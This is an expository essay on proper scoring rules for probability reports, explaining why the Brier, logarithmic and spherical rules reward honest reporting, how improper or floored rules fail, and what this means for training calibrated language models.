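# Proper scoring rules for learning agents, and whether the Brier rule agrees with the others

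## Scoring a probability report

A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated probability based on the event that follows. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade rain forecasts, economists use them to find out what people expect, and machine learning researchers use them to train and test systems that output probabilities. A rule is proper if an agent can get its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. The best known of the many proper rules is the Brier rule, which is the squared difference between the report and the outcome. People who use it often say that any other proper rule would have given the same results, but whether this is true depends on which results they mean.

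### Paying an agent the probability it gave

The most obvious way to pay for a probability fails. Suppose an agent believes that it will rain tomorrow with probability 0.7. It reports some number q, and a client pays it q dollars if it rains and 1 − q dollars if it stays dry, so that the pay always equals the probability the agent gave to what happened. If the agent reports 0.7, it expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 dollars. If it reports 1, it gets a full dollar with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, so it expects 0.70. For any report the expected pay is

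0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which grows with q all the way to q = 1. An agent with a belief of 0.51 would also report 1, and so would an agent with a belief of 0.99. The client learns which side of one half the belief lies on and nothing else. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, works the example with three kinds of weather: a forecaster who believes in sun at 70%, cloud at 20% and rain at 10% expects 0.54 from honesty and 0.70 from claiming that sun is certain.

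Machine learning has an equivalent of the rain client's payment, though it is harder to spot. Suppose a model spreads probability over several possible answers, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model's expected reward, like the client's payment, is the probability given to the correct answer. *SanSi* (2026), which presents a model for choosing among fixed options, concludes that such a reward trains the answer but not the probability. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts, for the same reason, that the reward will lead to overconfidence. Both papers describe a fix, which is to subtract the probability the model gave to the drawn answer from the reward. With this penalty on confidence, each training step on average follows the downward slope of the Brier loss.

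### The Brier loss and the definition of proper

Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier loss of a report q is (q − x)². An agent with belief p expects to lose (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, and the sum simplifies:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, justifies its use of the Brier rule with one line of algebra: the expected loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where p is the probability the agent believes and q is the one it reports. The agent controls only q, and the square is zero only when q = p, so reporting its actual belief minimizes its expected loss. An agent that believes 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.30 if it reports 1.

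The term p(1 − p) is the honest loss, written H(p), which is the loss an agent expects when it reports what it believes. The term (q − p)² is the expected loss added by misreporting. In *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, Hoessly (2025) shows that an error of 0.1 in the report adds only 0.01 to the expected loss, whatever the true probability, while a rise in the true probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.07 to a perfect forecaster's expected loss. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives an example of a smaller misreport, in which a person who believes 0.6 and announces 0.65 raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425. Even a perfect forecaster does not score zero. When Hoessly simulated events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and reported those probabilities, the median loss was 0.167.

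The general definition needs only a loss L(q, x). A rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report has a lower expected loss than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Some authors, such as Neyman, use "proper" only for strictly proper rules. The sign convention also varies. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards to maximise. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat them as penalties and note that most of the newer literature does the same. From here on, a score is a loss, so lower is better, and a reward is minus the loss.

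A rule that gives every report the same score is proper but not strictly proper, because honesty scores as well as any other report but no better. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer honesty. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, then asked it to state its confidence in words. Unlike the drawn probabilities above, this stated confidence did not affect the reward. On questions that require combining several paragraphs of text, the model answered 63.0% correctly and had an average Brier loss of 0.37, the same loss it would have had by claiming full confidence in every answer. The model was already badly overconfident before training, and the reward gave it no incentive to correct this.

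Improper rules still pass for proper ones in current papers. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, let language models play a game in which the model answers a question, states a confidence and sees a score. Their main rule is logarithmic and strictly proper. They also discuss an alternative in which a right and a wrong answer at the same confidence earn equal and opposite amounts, and they call this strictly proper too. It is not. If the amount at confidence c is f(c), a model that is right with probability p expects

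p·f(c) − (1 − p)·f(c) = (2p − 1)·f(c),

so for every p above one half the best confidence is the one with the largest f(c). The belief again affects only the choice between two extremes. Fang and colleagues report that their method holds up under a change of scoring rule, but a comparison of this kind sets a proper rule against an improper one, and it is no evidence that proper rules are interchangeable.

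### Brier's rule and Good's

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, addressed a problem at the US Weather Bureau. A forecaster graded by an arbitrary score may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and he proposed squared error as a score that gives forecasters no reason to do it. His version sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so for rain and no rain it equals twice (q − x)² and ranges from 0 to 2. He illustrated it with ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. A section of the Bureau then used the score for several months on experimental six-hour rain forecasts. It met some criticism at first, most of which Brier attributed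 to misunderstanding or to disillusionment at how rarely anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952. Its loss is −ln of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. If the agent believes p and reports q, its expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Setting the slope to zero gives q = p, so this rule is also strictly proper. Unlike the Brier loss, the logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so an agent that gives probability 0 to something that then happens has an infinite loss. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the computer scientist John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general property, in 1956. Later theorems showed how to build a proper rule from any suitable concave curve of honest losses, so there are infinitely many. Textbooks most often compare Brier's and Good's rules with the spherical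 rule. Its loss is 1 − x/L, where x is the probability given to what happened and L is the length of the reported probability vector.

An agent with a belief of 0.7 expects the following losses under the improper linear rule, whose loss is |q − x|, and under the two classical proper rules.

| Report q | Linear | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
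| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

When an agent's belief is 0.7, the Brier and logarithmic rules both give the lowest expected penalty for reporting 0.7. Under the Brier rule, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally bad because each is 0.2 away from the belief, but under the logarithmic rule 0.9 is clearly worse.

### What honesty means for a learning agent

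Brier had human forecasters in mind, such as those at the Weather Bureau. A forecaster has an opinion about how likely rain is tomorrow, and separately decides what probability to report. A proper scoring rule removes one reason for the two to differ, because the forecaster cannot expect a better score from reporting a probability they don't believe.

A learning agent is a system whose reports change, through training or repeated feedback, so that its score improves. Most often it is a neural network that outputs the report, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps to lower the loss. In the game of Fang and colleagues, the network stays fixed, and the model reads a record of its earlier scores before each new question. In both cases, the system may have no second probability, the one it "really" holds, to compare with the report.

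The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) distinguish two readings of properness. The first concerns honesty. A person who believes the probability is p expects a worse score if they report anything else. The second concerns accuracy. Suppose two people honestly report their beliefs about a long run of events, each with true probability p, and one believes the probability is p while the other believes it is some other value. Under any strictly proper rule, the first person ends up with the better score. This second reading doesn't depend on anyone being tempted to lie, so it also applies to a system that has nothing to lie about.

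Waghmare and Ziegel state this precisely as a theorem. Let X be all the information the agent has in a given case, and let the agent's report depend on X. A rule is strictly proper exactly when the average loss over all cases is lowest for the agent whose report, at each value of X, equals the probability of the event given that value. The theorem does not refer to the agent's beliefs, so for a learning agent p is the probability of the event given the agent's information, and an honest report is one that equals p. If a system sees only a barometer, and it rains on 70% of the days with today's reading, its honest report is 0.7, even if a meteorologist with satellite pictures would say 0.95. *ConfTuner* (2025), on training language models to state their confidence, describes classifiers trained on the Brier loss as becoming calibrated in this sense without any separate instruction about confidence.

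For language models, "information" has to include what the model can compute. Damani and colleagues observe in a footnote that once a model has committed to an answer, the answer is right or wrong, so its objective probability of being right is 1 or 0. The answer is uncertain only to a predictor with limited information or computation. A model may have every fact it needs to work out a sum and still be unable to do so in the steps available. It should then report the probability that fits what it can work out.

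### Why calibration is not enough

The usual check on a set of reports is calibration, which means that 70% of the events given a probability of 70% happen, and likewise for every other number the agent uses. Anyone can check this from records, without knowing the true probability of any single event.

A calibration test is easy to pass. Suppose half of all days are stormy, with rain on 90% of them, and half are clear, with rain on 10%. An agent that can tell the two apart and reports 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly is calibrated. So is an agent that ignores the sky and reports the base rate, 0.5, every day, because it rains on half of all days. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second. Expected calibration error, a widely used measure that sorts reports into bins and averages the gap between report and frequency, would in the long run give both agents a perfect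 score of zero.

An agent that knows only the base rate is honest when it reports the base rate. If it can also see the sky, that report is no longer honest, though it is just as well calibrated. Brier warned in 1950 that agreement between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, since one must also know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery call this sharpness, and describe the aim of forecasting as the most sharpness that calibration allows.

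A low Brier loss does not prove that an agent is calibrated, because the loss from accurate reports depends on how predictable the events are. In Hoessly's simulations of medical risks, reports that were 0.1 too high for every patient had a median loss of 0.064 in a population where most risks were low, while perfectly accurate reports had a median loss of 0.168 in another population. Losses are therefore comparable only between agents that predict the same events.

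### Four meanings of "the same results"

The remark that any proper rule would give the same results is true of strictly proper rules if "results" means the best report. By definition, every strictly proper rule gives the lowest expected loss at q = p, so an agent that minimises its expected loss and can report any probability will report p.

Agreement between scoring rules can refer to the course of training. An agent in training has not yet reached the minimum, and it learns from a limited number of cases. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules with the same minimum lead to different estimates in finite samples, and that some are much easier to compute with than others.

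Many agents choose an answer or an action as well as reporting a probability, so the score can affect that choice too. Damani and colleagues prove that a reward combining correctness with a Brier term leads the agent to give the most probable answer and report its confidence honestly. They extend the result to other bounded proper rules but note that it fails for the logarithmic rule.

Agreement between scoring rules can also mean that they rank agents in the same order. With enough data, an agent that reports the true probabilities ranks first under every strictly proper rule, but Waghmare and Ziegel stress that the order of imperfect agents can differ between rules, however much data there is. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users by the Brier rule and Metaculus by the logarithmic rule, so two people could finish in opposite orders on the two sites even if each made the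 same forecasts on both.

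## Testing whether a scoring rule is proper

A short calculation settles whether a scoring rule is proper. Take an agent with belief p and write down the loss it expects from a report q:

p·L(q, 1) + (1 − p)·L(q, 0).

To test a scoring rule, we hold the belief p fixed and find the report q that minimizes the expected loss. The rule is proper if q = p is a minimizer for every p from 0 to 1, and strictly proper if no other report ever ties with it. A single belief at which another report does better shows that the rule is not proper, but no number of successful examples proves that it is.

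Multiplying every loss by the same positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on what happened, never changes the outcome of this test. Waghmare and Ziegel call rules that differ only in these ways equivalent. The main rule of Fang and colleagues is equivalent to the logarithmic rule, although it looks unfamiliar. On a question with k possible answers, a model that states confidence c scores log₂(kc) if it is right and log₂(k(1 − c)/(k − 1)) if it is wrong. The factors k and k/(k − 1) only add constants to the logarithmic score, so that a blind guess at confidence 1/k scores zero.

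### Three rules that pass

The expected loss under the Brier rule is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q = p. Its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p).

For the logarithmic rule, the expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), with slope

−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p)/(q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected loss therefore falls until q reaches p and rises after that. Finding a zero slope at p isn't enough, because a zero slope can also mark a maximum, or a local minimum where the expected loss is higher than at some other report.

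For the spherical rule, let r = √(q² + (1 − q)²) be the length of the reported probability vector. The expected loss is

1 − (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))/r,

and after some algebra its slope comes out as (q − p)/r³, which again has the sign of q − p. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, remarks that this rule looks odd until one reads it geometrically. Draw the belief as an arrow from the origin to the point (p, 1 − p) and the report as an arrow to (q, 1 − q). The expected loss is then 1 minus the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The agent controls only the angle, and the loss is lowest when the angle is zero. Both arrows end on the same straight line, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so if they point the same way they are the same arrow.

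### Building a rule from its honest loss

All three slopes are q − p multiplied by something positive, and this is no coincidence. McCarthy in 1956 and the statistician Leonard Savage in 1971 found a formula that covers every proper rule. Savage described his own version as "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous one, along with an extension to outcomes of any kind. For a yes-or-no event, the theorem states that a rule is proper exactly when there is a concave curve H such that

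L(q, x) = H(q) + H′(q)(x − q),

where H′ is the slope of H. A curve is concave if it bends downwards like a dome, so that a straight line between two of its points never passes above it. The rule is strictly proper exactly when the dome has no flat or straight stretches. The curve H turns out to be the honest loss.

The theorem is easiest to see in a graph with the belief p on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the expected loss on the vertical axis. Each report q gives a straight line that runs from L(q, 0) on the left edge to L(q, 1) on the right edge. An agent with belief p minimizes its expected loss by choosing the report whose line is lowest at p. Under a proper rule, the line for report q is tangent to the dome H at p = q and lies on or above it everywhere else.

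Under the Brier rule, an agent that honestly reports its belief p expects a loss of p(1 − p). At p = 0.7, this curve has a height of 0.21 and a slope of −0.4. The tangent at that point reaches 0.21 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.09 at p = 1, which is the loss from reporting 0.7 when the event happens. At p = 0 it reaches 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.49, the loss when the event does not happen. An agent that believes 0.5 but reports 0.7 expects a loss equal to the tangent's height at p = 0.5, which is 0.29. Reporting 0.5 would give an expected loss of 0.25, so misreporting adds 0.04.

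The proof has two directions. Suppose first that a concave H is given and that the losses come from the formula. An agent with belief p expects x to equal p on average, so its expected loss from report q is H(q) + H′(q)(p − q), the height of the tangent at q above the point p. A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so

H(p) ≤ H(q) + H′(q)(p − q).

The left side is the expected loss from reporting p, and the right side is the expected loss from reporting q. No report has a lower expected loss than p, so the rule is proper. If H has no straight stretches, the tangent touches it only at q, so every report other than p has a higher expected loss.

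Now suppose instead that the rule is proper, and let H(p) be its honest loss. Then H(p) is the height of the lowest line at p. The lowest of a set of straight lines always forms a concave curve. To see why, take the belief halfway between a and b, and the report whose line is lowest there. That line's height at the halfway point is the average of its heights at a and b, which are at least H(a) and H(b) respectively. So H at the halfway point is at least the average of H(a) and H(b), and the same argument works for any other point between them. The line for report q meets H at q and never passes below it, so it is tangent to H there, with slope H′(q). That point and slope determine the line, and its heights at the two edges give back the formula.

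If H has a corner, many lines touch it there without crossing, and the rule may use any of them. The graph of H for the logarithmic rule becomes vertical at 0 and 1, so the rule's loss is infinite when the agent gave probability 0 to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery's theorem allows an infinite loss only in that case.

The theorem also gives a second way to test a rule, which is to compute the honest loss H and check that it is concave and that L(q, 1) − L(q, 0) equals its slope at q. Both checks are necessary. For the linear loss |q − x|, the honest loss 2p(1 − p) is concave, but L(q, 1) − L(q, 0) is 1 − 2q, while the slope of H at q is 2 − 4q. The line showing the expected loss from reporting q therefore crosses the graph of H, except when q = 1/2. For example, an agent that believes the probability is 0.6 expects to lose 0.48 if it reports 0.6 but only 0.46 if it reports 0.7.

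The theorem also lets us build new proper rules by starting from a dome and taking its tangents. Gneiting and Raftery mention the dome √(p(1 − p)), which other statisticians have linked to boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Its tangents give a loss of ½√((1 − q)/q) if the event happens and ½√(q/(1 − q)) if it does not. This rule is proper because it comes from a dome, though few people would guess that from the formulas.

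### The price of a small error

The cost of misreporting is the gap between the tangent at q and the dome at p:

H(q) + H′(q)(p − q) − H(p).

Mathematicians call such a gap a Bregman divergence, after Lev Bregman, who introduced it in 1967. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* point out that McCarthy had the same idea about ten years earlier. The gap grows faster where the dome bends more sharply. The weight function w(p), which is minus the second derivative of H, measures this bend. When the report is close to the belief, the gap is about ½w(p)(q − p)². Differentiating the tangent's height with respect to q always gives (q − p)·w(q), which explains the pattern in the three slopes above.

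| Rule | Honest loss H(p) | Weight w(p) | w at 0.5 | w at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | p(1 − p) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logarithmic | −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 4 | 101 |
| Spherical | 1 − √(p² + (1 − p)²) | 1/(p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2) | 2.83 | 1.03 |

Doubling every loss doubles w and changes nothing else, so the overall size of w matters little. The shape of w distinguishes one proper rule from another. Between a belief of 0.5 and a belief of 0.99, the penalty for a small error stays constant under the Brier rule, rises about 25-fold under the logarithmic rule and falls by almost two thirds under the spherical rule.

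These shapes explain why, at a belief of 0.7, the Brier rule penalises reports of 0.5 and 0.9 equally, while the logarithmic rule penalises 0.9 more. The spherical rule penalises 0.5 more, with an extra penalty of 0.054 for 0.5 and 0.033 for 0.9.

### The weight as a mixture of decisions

A weight function can also describe the decisions that people will base on a report. Schervish (1989) showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that a general method covers both every proper rule for yes-or-no events and all simple choices between two actions.

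Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 3, and getting wet is a loss of 7. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 3(1 − p) with the umbrella and 7p without it. Carrying it has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.3, so the cut-off for this decision is 0.3. By the same calculation, if a needless precaution is a loss of c and a missing precaution is a loss of 1 − c, the cut-off is c.

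Another score is the loss to a person who acts on the report. If the report is above a cut-off c, the person takes the precaution and loses c if the event does not happen. If the report is below c, the person does nothing and loses 1 − c if the event happens. This score is proper because reporting the true belief always leads to the choice with the lower expected loss. It is not strictly proper because all reports on the same side of c lead to the same action. With c = 0.5 and the losses doubled, the average score is the error rate of a classifier that answers yes whenever its probability exceeds one half.

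Schervish's representation adds up such scores over all cut-offs, with weight w(c) on each:

L(q, 1) = ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c)·w(c) dc,
L(q, 0) = ∫ from 0 to q of c·w(c) dc.

With w = 2, the integrals are (1 − q)² and q², the two Brier losses. With w = 1/(c(1 − c)), they are −ln q and −ln(1 − q), the two logarithmic losses. The Brier rule gives every cut-off equal weight, while the logarithmic rule gives the most weight to cut-offs near 0 and 1, where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. The weight combines how often a decision comes up with how much is at stake in it. It need not be a probability distribution over decisions, and for the logarithmic rule it cannot be one, because its total is infinite.

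On this reading, a person who believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 makes wrong decisions only when the cut-off is between 0.7 and 0.9. At a cut-off of 0.8, the person takes a precaution that the belief does not justify, and the expected loss is 0.1, the distance from the belief to the cut-off. Adding up these losses over the range with weight 2 gives 0.04, the expected Brier loss due to misreporting. The corresponding logarithmic loss is higher because w is larger in this range and increases as the cut-off approaches 1.

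It also shows that a proper rule is strictly proper exactly when w gives some weight to every interval of cut-offs, however short. If w gave no weight to cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.6, an agent with a belief of 0.5 could report anything in that range without penalty, because the report would not change any decision that carries weight.

Philosophers who measure the accuracy of beliefs need a proper rule for their arguments, but the idea of being close to the truth doesn't seem to rule out improper measures such as |q − x|. Levinstein uses Schervish's theorem to justify proper rules by practical success instead. A person who does not yet know which decisions lie ahead can value a belief by its average loss over the decisions that may come up. This average is always proper, because in each decision a person expects to do best by acting on the belief they hold. On this account no single rule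 is correct, and any proper rule could be right for someone, depending on the decisions they expect to face. Gneiting and Raftery note that Schervish's theorem requires the losses to be continuous from one side, so the rigorous form of Savage's theorem covers slightly more rules.

### More than two outcomes

With several possible outcomes, the report is a list of probabilities q = (q₁, …, qₙ) that add up to 1. Savage's formula becomes

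L(q, i) = H(q) + h(q)·(eᵢ − q),

where i is the outcome that happened, eᵢ is the list with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, h(q) is the gradient of H, which collects its slopes in each direction, and the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up. For three outcomes the dome stands over a triangle with one outcome at each corner, and every report has a tangent plane. The heights of that plane above the corners are the three losses.

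The same proof works with planes in place of lines. *Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts* (2025), an online tutorial that uses rewards rather than losses, gives a short version. For a fixed report, the graph of the expected reward against the true probabilities is a plane. This plane meets the graph of the expected reward for honest reporting where the true probabilities equal the report, and it never rises above that graph, so it must be the tangent plane at that point.

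The honest losses of the three rules, and what each charges for a misreport, are as follows.

| Rule | Honest loss H(p) | Cost of reporting q |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 − Σ pᵢ² | Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² |
| Logarithmic | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) |
| Spherical | 1 − ‖p‖ | ‖p‖(1 − cos θ) |

Here ‖p‖ is the length of the belief vector and θ is the angle between belief and report. The logarithmic rule's honest loss is Shannon's entropy, and its extra loss from misreporting is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, both standard quantities in information theory. With two outcomes, the Brier entries are twice those for the one-number version (q − x)². Neyman's weather forecaster, who gives sun a 70% chance, cloud 20% and rain 10%, expects a Brier loss of 0.46 from an honest report and 0.60 from declaring sun certain. The two losses are 0.27 and 0.30 under the spherical rule, and 0.80 and infinity under the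 logarithmic rule.

A single weight function no longer describes the rule, because the dome can bend by different amounts in different directions. The rule may penalize moving probability from sun to cloud more than moving the same amount from sun to rain. Waghmare and Ziegel treat the bending as a local measure of distance between probability lists, and each proper rule has its own such measure.

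Another way to score several outcomes is to apply a yes-or-no rule to each outcome separately and add up the results. The sum is proper if each part is. This gives the usual version of the Brier rule but a different version of the logarithmic rule. If the forecaster above reports honestly and the sun shines, the usual logarithmic loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36, while the sum over all three outcomes is −ln 0.7 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.9 = 0.69. Levinstein uses the summed version, while most machine learning papers use the usual one.

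Adding up improper scores can favour absurd beliefs over sensible ones. In Levinstein's example, an urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. Whichever ball comes out, a person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, while a person who gives each colour a probability of 0 has a total error of only 1. Under the Brier rule, the first person has the lower loss, 2/3 compared with 1.

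### Small changes that break a proper rule

Levinstein also considers the straight-line distance between the reported probabilities and the truth, which is the square root of the summed Brier loss. Someone who believes 0.9 expects a distance of 0.25 from an honest report and 0.14 from a report of 1, so taking the root makes the rule improper. This happens only when the root is taken for each event separately, because the root of an average Brier loss ranks agents exactly as the average does.

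A more common alteration avoids the logarithmic rule's infinite losses by replacing any probability below a small floor, such as 0.001, with the floor itself before taking the logarithm. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to search the news and forecast events. They mostly use the Brier rule, but one comparison also uses a logarithmic score with this floor. They prove in an appendix that the floored score is not proper.

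Their counterexample works for any belief close enough to certainty that the other outcome's probability falls below the floor. For example, an agent may believe that an event has probability 0.9995. If the event doesn't happen, an honest report and a report of 1 both have a loss of −ln 0.001 = 6.91, because the floor raises the probabilities they give that outcome, 0.0005 and 0, to 0.001. If the event does happen, the report of 1 has no loss and the honest report has a small one. The expected loss is therefore 0.0040 for the honest report and 0.0035 for the report of 1.

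The flaw also affects beliefs outside the counterexample. With a belief of 0.998, an honest report never reaches the floor, but its expected loss is 0.0144, compared with 0.0138 for a report of 1. Under the floored score, reporting certainty has a lower expected loss than reporting honestly for beliefs above about 0.9973 or below about 0.0027. A programmer who tested the rule numerically with beliefs and reports in whole percentages would miss this, because at a belief of 0.99 the honest report still has the lower expected loss, 0.056 compared with 0.069 for a report of 1.

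A simple repair is to limit the report instead of the score. Before applying the logarithmic rule, the program lowers every report above 0.999 to 0.999 and raises every report below 0.001 to 0.001. All reports above 0.999 then score the same, so even a report of 1 incurs a small loss when the event happens. The rule is proper over the whole range and strictly proper between the two limits. Fang and colleagues similarly cap the model's stated confidence at 0.99. The Brier rule doesn't need these limits because its losses are never infinite.

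### The comparison in REHEARSE

Fang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of scoring rule matters in their confidence game, which they ran on 50 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They compared the logarithmic rule with the "symmetric linear" rule, which is improper, though they take it to be strictly proper. Under the linear rule, a model with confidence c earns c − ¼ for a right answer and loses c − ¼ for a wrong one.

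A model that is right with probability p expects to earn

(2p − 1)(c − ¼),

which is a straight line in c, so the best confidence lies at one end of the allowed range from 0.25 to 0.99. A model that is right 60% of the time expects 0.07 if it states 0.60 and 0.148 if it states 0.99. One that is right 40% of the time, well above chance, does best by stating 0.25.

The comparison tested two language models on academic knowledge and school mathematics problems, with five repetitions of each combination. The logarithmic rule did better on 11 of 16 measurements. On average, its calibration error was lower by 0.011 and its Brier loss by 0.007, but both gaps were smaller than the typical variation between repetitions. Fang and colleagues conclude that other teams can pick whichever proper rule is easier to set up.

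The result does not support that advice, since only one of the two rules was proper. It also does not show that an improper rule is harmless for an agent that learns from its score, because the score had little influence here. Before each new question, the models read a record of the game that also listed the right answers, the running accuracy, the average confidence and a label for whether the model had been overconfident so far. A model can learn that it is overconfident from any of these, whichever rule produces the points. The game also contributed only a small part of the improvement. In a separate test on four models, the average calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.166 when the prompt only asked the model to think step by step, and to 0.130 when the prompt also included the record of the game.

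## Choosing between the Brier rule and other proper rules

All strictly proper rules have the same best report, so the choice between them must depend on other differences, such as how heavily they penalize each kind of mistake or how much they reward finding out more. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* leave open the question of the best reasons for using a proper rule other than the logarithmic one. Defenders of the Brier rule offer several reasons for using it.

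### The case for the Brier rule

For a yes-or-no event the Brier loss never exceeds 1, so an agent that reports 0 for an event that happens can still bring its average loss back down with later successes. Under the logarithmic rule, that report makes its average loss infinite permanently. Very small reports cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose an agent has honestly reported 0.9 or 0.1 on 100 events, with an average loss close to what it should expect, 0.09 under the Brier rule and 0.325 under the logarithmic rule. It then gives one more event a probability of one in a million, and the event happens. Its average loss rises by about 10% under the Brier rule and about 41% under the logarithmic rule.

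In *Foresight Arena*, agents submit each probability as a whole number from 0 to 10,000, in hundredths of a percent, and a program on a blockchain computes the scores. The program can accept any of these numbers under the Brier rule, but its designers would have to keep probabilities away from 0 and 1 if they used the logarithmic rule.

Under the Brier rule, the expected score lost by misreporting, (q − p)², also depends only on the size of the error. It is the same at every belief, and it doesn't change if belief and report are swapped. The table gives the expected score lost through the same error, 0.09, at two beliefs.

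| Belief and report | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief 0.9, report 0.99 | 0.0081 | 0.144 | 0.0046 |
| Belief 0.5, report 0.59 | 0.0081 | 0.016 | 0.0112 |

Values can be compared only within a column, because the scale of each rule is arbitrary. The penalty for the error near certainty is almost nine times the penalty for the error in the middle under the logarithmic rule, but less than half the penalty for the error in the middle under the spherical rule.

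Whether even treatment is good depends on how people use the report. An engineer who hears 0.99 instead of 0.9 expects one failure in a hundred when there will be ten, and may leave out a backup that the plant needs. Hearing 0.59 instead of 0.5 lowers the expected failures from 50 in a hundred to 41, which matters less to most decisions about a backup. But someone betting at close to even odds stands to lose more money from the second error.

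### Selten's axioms

The economist Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, gave the most complete argument for the Brier rule. He wanted to compare rival theories that predict the results of experiments with probabilities, and he listed four properties that a score for this purpose should have:

- Symmetry: renumbering the outcomes does not change the score.
- Elongational invariance: adding an outcome to the list, with a reported probability of 0, does not change the score.
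- Incentive compatibility: the rule is strictly proper.
- Neutrality: the cost of reporting q with belief p equals the cost of reporting p with belief q.

Selten proved that only the Brier rule has all four properties, apart from rules that differ from it by a positive factor and an added constant. The logarithmic and spherical rules have the first three but lack the fourth, neutrality. A defender of the logarithmic rule therefore has to reject neutrality as a requirement.

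For yes-or-no events, neutrality and properness are enough to single out the Brier rule. Write H for the honest loss, as before, and set the cost of reporting q with belief p equal to the cost with the two exchanged. After rearranging, the condition is

(H(q) − H(p))/(q − p) = (H′(p) + H′(q))/2.

The left side is the slope of the line between two points on the curve H, and the right side is the average of the curve's slopes at those points. The two sides are equal for every pair of points only if H is a parabola, and every proper rule whose honest loss is a parabola is equivalent to the Brier rule. Bickel (2007) notes in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that Leonard Savage had already proved this case in 1971.

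The case for neutrality is easiest to see with two theories, one of which is right. Suppose one gives an event a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.99. Under the logarithmic rule, the average penalty for the 0.99 theory is 0.144 if the true probability is 0.9, but the average penalty for the 0.9 theory is only 0.071 if the true probability is 0.99. The logarithmic rule therefore penalizes the bolder theory more for being wrong, and this difference is set before anyone has looked at the data. Under the Brier rule, the average penalty for the wrong theory is 0.0081 in both cases.

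A defender of the logarithmic rule can reply that the two mistakes are different. Suppose one theory gives an event a probability of 0 and another gives it 0.01. If the event ever happens, it refutes the first theory. If it never happens, the evidence against the second theory builds up slowly and never becomes conclusive. The logarithmic penalties reflect this difference. The penalty is infinite for a forecast of 0 when the true probability is 0.01, but only 0.01 for a forecast of 0.01 when the true probability is 0. The Brier penalty is 0.0001 in both cases. Neutrality is reasonable if the score should measure how far apart two theories are, but much less appealing if it should measure how strongly the evidence counts against one of them.

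Bickel recounts a similar, older dispute. Daniel Friedman wanted scoring rules to be "effective", meaning that a report closer to the belief, by some measure of distance, always has a better expected score. He proved that the Brier and spherical rules are effective and conjectured that the logarithmic rule is not effective under any measure of distance. Robert Nau replied in 1985 that effectiveness adds only a kind of transitivity among probability distributions, and that it is hard to say why a scoring rule should have this property.

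### The case for the logarithmic rule

Statisticians call a rule local if its loss depends only on the probability given to what happened, as the logarithmic loss does. With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only local proper rule, up to scaling and an added constant. With two outcomes, every rule is local, because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other. *Foresight Arena* mentions the uniqueness without the condition on the number of outcomes, but its questions have yes-or-no answers, so the result doesn't apply to them.

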